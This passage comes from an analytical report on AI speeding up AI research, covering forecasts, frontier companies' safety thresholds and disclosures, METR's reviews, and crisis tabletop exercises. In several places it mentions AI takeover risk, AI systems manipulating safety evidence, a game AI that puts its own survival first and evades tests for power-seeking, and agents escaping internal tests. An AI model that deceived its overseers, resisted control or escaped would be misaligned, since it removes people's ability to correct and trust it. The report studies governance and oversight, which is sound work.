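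These numbers are good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do reliably in an office. They are less useful for judging the loop, partly because the 80% standard is demanding. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October, so their horizon at 50% reliability is probably around two hours, roughly ten times their horizon at 80%. Some of the tasks may also be impossible as described. If 15% of them are, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80%. Naam acknowledged this objection and tried to answer it.

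The comparison also leaves out Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic hasn't released equally detailed data. Naam called Anthropic's redactions to METR's report irresponsible. The redactions weaken the case for acceleration because outsiders can't examine the best evidence, but they aren't evidence that acceleration didn't happen.

### Slow institutions

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how long people and organisations take to change than on what AI can do. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work a computer can check and its performance on open-ended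 work.

GovAI accepted part of this. It said that even AI systems better than people at everything might not greatly speed up technological progress, because scientists would still have to run physical experiments, manufacturers would have to obtain special materials, and companies would have to comply with regulations.

But an AI company can put a new model to work on research almost as soon as it has one, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to slow the loop. Some harms can also spread faster than institutions can respond. GovAI gives the example of a virus, which copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to each patient. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and it would be just as useful if they were wrong about the pace.

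The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) suggested in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that discussions of AI safety may give the explosion too much attention. He had earlier written, in his introduction to Naam's September essay, that AI would look godlike by 2040 whether or not an intelligence explosion happened in 2027. This is a reason to prepare for powerful AI either way, though thirteen extra years would make the preparation much easier.

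### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts about an intelligence explosion often concern different events. Those of the AI Futures Project are unusually precise. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. In the group's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world with no AI. Such a company could still work faster with people than without them.

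Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without people. In a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. The same month, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high.

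| Forecaster | Event | Timing and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human ones without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Clark | An AI system can build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
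| Erdil | Full automation | Median estimate 2040 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Christiano | AI takes over from people | High risk by late 2029 |

Lifland and colleagues disagree most clearly with Erdil, who gives a lower probability to nearly the same level of ability despite allowing an extra year. Christiano's warning is about control, and a takeover might happen without an explosion or might not follow one. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, so a long pause in 2027 wouldn't prove them wrong.

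Their forecast dates changed a lot in under three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. At that point Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The largest single reason for the change since then was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

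Few of the simulated futures matched METR's estimate. Among those that did, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A mismatch that large may mean the model is wrong, in which case the few matching futures are a poor guide. The same forecasters' simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these rely on figures from Anthropic or on what its staff say about their own productivity, so they aren't independent confirmation.

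The group has erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, with benchmarks improving more slowly than they expected. They later raised the figure to about 75%. By November, however, they estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

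### What researchers thought in 2025

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, before most of this evidence existed. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen also expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

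Participants mentioned compute as a possible limit in eleven interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with good ideas from carrying them out, and both optimists and sceptics often expected the first to be harder to automate. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles.

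Participants explained this divide in different ways. Company researchers said they had watched confident objections fail every couple of years. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI, and sceptics added that companies have investors to impress. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a frontier company, so company researchers may have held that belief before they joined.

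The sample wasn't random, and people who had thought about the subject may have been more willing to talk, so the counts don't represent the whole field. The milestones are still useful because participants named them in advance. One participant said to watch for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Little more than a year later, Cotra estimated a gain about that large at Anthropic, though the estimate is very uncertain.

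### Words and evidence

Some of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means, and would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Two of the economists behind the Cunningham model surveyed uses of the term in a July note for METR (2026). Some writers, including Patel, use it whenever AI helps improve AI, so for them it has already begun. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, while Anthropic uses it only for a process that runs without people.

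Sources also define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, which no real system could achieve. GovAI uses it for years of progress compressed into months or less. If progress sped up tenfold for a year and then slowed, that would be an explosion by GovAI's definition but not by Cunningham and colleagues', and a company would need to prepare for it in either case.

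Other disagreements depend on facts that companies could measure. Whether compute will stall the loop depends largely on whether experiments must get larger as the newest models do, and a lab could check how often the results of its small experiments correctly predict those of large ones. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on spending in the last of those four categories.

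The METR note found no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The dispute between Reed and Patel may be the easiest to test. Reed's argument will be weaker if automated research makes new models much better at work they had no chance to practise, and Patel's will be weaker if they improve only at coding, mathematics and their own benchmarks.

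## Thresholds in company safety policies

A company can prepare for an intelligence explosion without first settling how likely one is. It can write down in advance that if its models reach a certain ability, or its research speeds up by a certain amount, it will tighten security, monitor its AI systems more closely or stop. Companies call these trigger points thresholds. A threshold works as a warning only if the company measures the right thing, someone is responsible for judging whether the threshold has been reached, and everyone knows what to do next.

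The alarm can fail in two ways. A false alarm wastes money and makes staff take the next one less seriously. A missed or late alarm leaves the company running a fast research programme with safeguards meant for a slow one. How sure the company should be before it acts depends on what each mistake would cost:

act if p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a crossed threshold would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability that the threshold has been crossed passes 10%. A false alarm that only triggers better record-keeping does little harm, so weak evidence is enough for that response, but halting a training run requires stronger evidence.

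### Where three companies draw the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) has a threshold for automated research and development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has two levels for machine-learning research. Security levels 3 and 4 in the table come from a five-level scale by RAND, a research institute. Level 4 is meant to stop most attacks by the most capable state hackers.

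| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Acceleration: AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
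| Safeguards | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better internal testing, reviewed risk reports | High: strong security controls. Critical: no further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Acceleration: security level 3. Automation: security level 4 |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can overrule it | Internal governance bodies |
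| Disclosure | Public risk report every three to six months, with redactions marked | Test results alongside major releases | Model cards; governments hear of serious risks that remain unmitigated |

These thresholds differ widely. If the rate of progress doubled at all three companies, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a doubling counts as "substantially" faster, and OpenAI would be well short of the fivefold speed its Critical level requires. OpenAI could reach its High level with no acceleration at all, because that level depends on how useful an assistant is to each researcher. The High level should therefore give the earliest warning of the three, but it may be hard to tell when it has been reached, because staff are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

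Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both research levels as not reached, according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company. FutureSearch estimated about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of them by the end of 2027. That estimate depends on what Google DeepMind chooses to report as well as on what its models do.

OpenAI's Critical level has the most drastic stated consequence, but OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of safety measures might depend on the rest of the industry.

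Other developers have paid less attention to automated research. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control but had no separate threshold for automated research. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Their companion study tested for risks including uncontrolled AI research.

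### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic explains its line with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much training compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a company that manages an 81-fold increase in one year is progressing twice as fast. For any other acceleration factor a:

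growth in effective compute in one year = 9^a

The new pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" this doubling. The standard of proof for the cause is lower, since it only has to be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, explains a substantial part of the doubling. The trend also has to look likely to bring further acceleration.

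Whether a company reaches the threshold depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused its speedup in 2025. If that faster period counts as sustained progress without AI, it becomes part of the baseline, and the company's progress has to be even faster to reach the threshold.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, was looser. It described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1 on 2 April, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company said that this did not significantly change the policy's substance.

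The company would have reached the threshold at very different times under the two readings. On Cotra's figures, doubling the pace of progress may take a fourfold to ninefold gain in researchers' productivity. Anthropic's research staff had already reported a median gain of about four times in March. They probably overestimated it, but if the threshold refers to productivity, the company might have crossed it before publishing the clarification.

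### The February report

On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in its policy, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The company admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite.

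In its February risk report, the first under the new rules, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument and found that the evidence did not support it. Part of the argument relied on a staff survey that was nearly useless for judging risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

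METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. Without that later evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. Anthropic was right this time, but the same survey might well have led it to the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

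METR also criticized Anthropic for arguing mainly that its models could not replace researchers, and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it, which is roughly what happened next. METR kept this criticism in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which allowed for corrections Anthropic planned to make.

### The August report

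Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August listed the revised research threshold among the changes since February. The company still considered the most serious risks low, but it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also described a stronger internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. A threshold that applied only to released products would not have covered that model.

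In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this report with a private version that METR was allowed to read, which was less definite. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

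METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows 76-fold in a year at a factor of 1.97 and 81-fold at a factor of two. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. METR's October estimate for Anthropic had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which corresponds to growth of between 27-fold and about 470-fold in the same example.

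Anthropic's public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, in the sense that it could not rule this out. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

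If they were wrong, Anthropic was almost four months late when it announced in November that it had met the threshold. At twice the old pace, that delay would cover nearly eight months' worth of progress.

A company in this position could ask how likely the true factor is to be above 2, which is more useful than asking whether the best estimate is. METR's October interval implies a chance of roughly one half. If a miss would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the company has reason to act at any chance above 10%. A false alarm would do fairly little harm, because Anthropic's planned measures at this threshold are mostly things a careful developer would want anyway.

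Several thresholds would also be better than one. A company might start the less disruptive precautions at a factor of 1.5 and the more disruptive ones at 2. Anthropic has written that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, but version 3.4 of its policy contains none for automated research.

### The November filings

The next statements came in documents for investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on Nasdaq, and American law requires a company that does this to describe the risks to its business. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the same passage.

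The first, filed on 26 October, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, the company added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the same amendment said internal estimates and expectations for future models showed that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.

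METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Cotra wrote that, on a plain reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. Its reasons were the abilities it expected its next models to have and how fast it was progressing overall, not the performance of the models it already had.

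In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both this and the statement in the filing can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's research as a whole.

Zinner gives the best argument for letting expectations trigger the alarm. By the time a new model's benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is already finished. A company that waits for proof will always be deciding about the previous generation of models, while the next may already be in training.

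Expectations are much harder for outsiders to check. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic had redacted. Outsiders cannot tell a careful forecast from a guess, and a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could forecast a slowdown. A company could make its forecasts easier to trust by giving dated copies to an outside evaluator, who would score them once the models existed.

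Investors give Anthropic mixed incentives. A prominent warning protects the company if something goes wrong, which is a reason to announce early that it has crossed a threshold. But faster research is also part of what it is selling to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing as a business plan built on recursive self-improvement, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals without it. This does not show that investors influenced the decision, but people who bought shares for the acceleration would probably not welcome a slowdown.

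### What crossing the line required

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. It called for the measures that the company had listed as its own plan:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
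- systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour, including hostile testing and study of the model's internal workings
- internal testing that finds more ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes do together
- risk reports on all of this, with at least one independent outside reviewer

Anthropic had begun some of this work long before November, launching the security projects by April. It completed the internal testing goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). For that goal, the company built an automated system to attack its own safeguards and compared the system with bug bounties run between April and September. The comparison covered only the filters against biological weapons, so it shows little about how well the company could catch a misbehaving research agent.

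In the November filing, Anthropic promised more reports and said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, and version 3.4 was still current (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter than its own commitments. At this threshold, it thinks a developer should make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing its models. The developer should also restrict what its own insiders can do, including the chief executive. And it should treat its safety evidence with suspicion, since AI systems may have produced much of it and could have manipulated it. Anthropic has not committed to meeting these standards if other developers do not, so the safeguards it has promised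 may fall short of what it thinks is needed.

The policy also sets no deadline for completing the planned measures after a threshold is crossed. Risk reports are due every three to six months, so the next one could appear as late as mid-February 2027. However, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

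The wording of the rule on outside review leaves another gap. The rule requires a full review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded "crosses the threshold". But the November decision was about future models and the overall pace, and Anthropic says its newest released model has not crossed it. Read literally, the rule might not require a full review of the next report. Skipping an outside review would still be hard to justify, because the company's plan for the threshold includes one.

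### Who makes the call, and who can change the rule

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to act on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. Both have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are creating the danger anyway.

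People inside the company have the best data and can act on it quickly, but an alarm would set back their own plans. Anthropic tries to reduce this conflict by giving the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers.

Outside reviewers' independence depends on the terms of their review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of another part of the August report. Anthropic used neither this right nor its right to redact, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR expected different terms in future. For a full review under version 3.4, reviewers may publish anything, including criticism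 of the company's conduct, except confidential information. They must also judge whether the company's redactions are reasonable.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could speed up other developers, which is a serious concern when developers are racing each other. This reason is less convincing for the August wording. Anthropic later let METR publish the figure of 1.97, so the number can't have been very sensitive, and "roughly two" would have revealed even less.

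The company can also rewrite the rule, and it issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The new text may take effect on the day it is published.

The February rewrite was the most controversial. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that crossed certain thresholds unless it could be sure the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and those who paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. It also said it couldn't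 specify years ahead which tests and safeguards would be right.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending Anthropic's rewritten policy on the day it came out, said that the company had always been free to revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar ones. Many readers had thought the old policy was more binding than it was.

Critics saw Anthropic's policy change as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered an October exchange between Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and pointed to costly choices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model.

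Competition from rivals is a reasonable argument against pausing, since one company's pause might achieve little, but it is a weaker reason for being vague about measurements. A company loses almost nothing to its competitors by stating how close it is to its own threshold, or by keeping the threshold in place long enough for others to see it crossed. When it has to change the definition, it could report its position under both the old and new wording in at least one more risk report.

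## Crisis exercises that have been run

In a tabletop exercise, people play the decision-makers in an invented crisis, and a facilitator tells them what happens next. This can give some idea of how the people named in a safety policy would decide in a hurry, with important facts missing and a rival close behind, which the policy alone can't show. Researchers and governments have run hundreds of these exercises about advanced AI, most of them about what a government should do.

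### A game based on *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, offers on its *About Us* page to run its tabletop exercise for other organisations. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, described one session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people sat round a conference table. Adler played the AI, another participant played the US president, a third played the chief of staff, and a fourth represented everyone who works on AI safety.

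Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI got better at most things, including training its own successors. If "a few months" means three, each minute of discussion represented about three days. The AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, so the session could show what people might do during an intelligence explosion, but not whether one would happen.

Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The resulting AI was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity. Dice are a reasonable method, since nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI system has the values its developers want. But with dice, luck largely determines how dangerous the AI is before anyone has made a decision.

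Adler also pointed out that a person can't play a superintelligence properly, because a real one would think of better plans. This probably makes the game too easy for the humans. But players may let the AI persuade them more readily than real officials would.

A change in the starting assumptions can reverse the result. In one variant, the American government was much more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China had those qualities and the American government did not. China had too little computing power and influence to make anyone else stop, and the AIs won easily. These were single games, so the details may not mean much, but the outcome clearly didn't depend only on the players' skill.

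The game in which the AIs won also included a power struggle inside an American AI company, where it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. The American companies' safety tests had missed the AI's desire for power because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. A real company could check who holds these controls and what its safety tests cover without playing the game.

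### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form role-play and later acquired fixed rules. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. Four were for groups from AI companies, and the rest were for think tanks, insurers, students and others. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A three-hour version exists, but the designers have found it hard to shorten the game further.

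Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its AI research effort without knowing what the others are doing. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then works out the results of everyone's choices at once. Research gradually unlocks more powerful technology, ending with AI that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

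Teams repeatedly stole one another's research and lied about their own. Company teams told governments how important safety was, but often left safety research until the end or tried to get someone else to pay for it. Governments often reacted to problems that had already appeared, and some were still working on misinformation when companies were close to building the most advanced AI. In a typical game, a score for global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one usually broke the agreement in secret.

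The most important finding for a capability surge is that no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, even though many of the players knew a good deal about AI safety. Deployment was the last decision in the game, and in almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the team a chance to wait. If each of about 40 games had the same independent chance of a delay, zero delays would suggest that the chance was below about 7%.

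That estimate describes how people play this game, though, and company leaders may behave differently. A chief executive could lose far more than a player who rolls badly, but also has investors to answer to and staff who have spent years on the model. It's hard to know whether the executive or the player would find it easier to wait.

Some teams stopped before they reached the most advanced systems. The facilitators thought these pauses had often prevented a catastrophe, but suspected that such caution was less realistic. Still, the contrast suggests that a company should set its conditions for stopping well before it has a finished model that it badly wants to use.

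Other patterns largely reflect the game's rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, which makes it unsurprising that governments kept falling behind. The evidence is also limited, because facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. The paper relies on the recollections of three people who designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper. They disclosed all of this.

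### RAND's games for presidential advisers

The research institute RAND runs much shorter exercises called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Ten to sixteen players play senior officials on the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players have two hours to deal with a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The crisis develops over two turns, and in each turn the players must recommend a course of action to the president.

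The players don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. Girven, writing for the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. The total has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. RAND publishes its findings in a report series titled *Infinite Potential*.

The scenario closest to a capability surge is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith described in *Infinite Potential* (2025) after six runs. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it says amounts to AGI, and asks the government for help.

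The players had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They also argued about what was slowing AI companies down. Many proposed more investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data. So if a developer reports a surge to the government hoping for help to slow down, the government might instead offer it more electricity.

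Players' recommendations depended heavily on their existing beliefs. Those most afraid of falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage favoured aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

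In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that players preferred very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

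| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Quickly lock down networks around the world | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so some players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. A developer could have a similar problem during a surge. Restricting its research agents, for example, would do little if the surge came from a discovery by its human staff. But the developer could tighten security and keep better records before it knew the cause.

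Players also found they didn't know which systems the government could shut down separately, or whether it could organise a large shutdown. They had no list of the infrastructure most at risk. They wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, but many noted that most of these experts work for private companies. They also wanted a detailed plan written before the crisis.

RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025, with 50 players in all. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Someone in government may know who can order a shutdown even if an analyst doesn't, so the evidence of a gap is stronger when the officials who would have to give the order don't know either.

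RAND has also run an exercise in which someone accidentally releases a virus generated with AI, causing a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants.

### Governments and developers together

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. The companies included OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CyberScoop (2024) reported that CISA worked with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department, while cybersecurity agencies from Britain, Australia, Canada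 and New Zealand observed.

CISA kept the details of the incident secret, as organisers of such exercises usually do. Participants had to decide what information to share, with whom, and how companies and agencies would work together. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a plan to turn lessons from this exercise and a second one into a playbook for future incidents. These arrangements could be useful in a surge, because a developer would need to know which official to call. However, an attack on an AI system is a familiar kind of emergency with an obvious victim, whereas a company whose research has suddenly sped up might not think anything has gone wrong.

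On 27 April 2026, the US Army brought 14 executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise. In the scenario, an enemy used AI during a future Indo-Pacific crisis to attack Army networks faster than people could defend them. The executives had to suggest existing AI tools that could help, and the Army hoped to start testing promising ones within 30 to 90 days (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). The exercise was closer to a meeting about what to buy than to a test of who would make decisions in an emergency.

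Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a broader exercise in spring 2025. People from government, universities and business spent a full day on possible futures for AI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report that followed, concluded that governments must prepare for a wide range of outcomes, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

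### The companies' own exercises

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios in which a catastrophe leads to a public and political revolt against AI. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, wrote that the executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

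OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and said it doesn't treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi did not report how many people took part, how long the exercises lasted or what the companies learned from them.

The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November elections and then try to shut AI down quickly, but would struggle because the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download many capable models. Much of the planning was about educating members of Congress. The companies thought new regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster.

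The exercises Curi described cover the political and public aftermath of a major incident linked to AI. Preparing for this is sensible and may lead to better laws, though it also serves the companies' interests. But a game that begins the day after a disaster leaves out the period when the company could still have prevented it. One possible cause Curi mentioned is a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests. In that case, someone at the company would have had to notice the escape and decide what to switch off before anyone had to face Congress.

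None of these sources shows a developer rehearsing a surge in its own research, though OpenAI's range of scenarios could include one, and a company might well keep such an exercise secret. In the published games where players control an AI company's research, the players are usually standing in for its real leaders. Real executives took part in the CISA and Army exercises, but those exercises weren't about the pace of their own research. The four games of Intelligence Rising for groups from AI companies came closest, but the players acted out a worldwide race over many years with made-up resources, and they didn't have to use their employer's actual procedures. Under Anthropic's fire-drill proposal, the real decision-makers would rehearse a research surge.

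### How much the games can show

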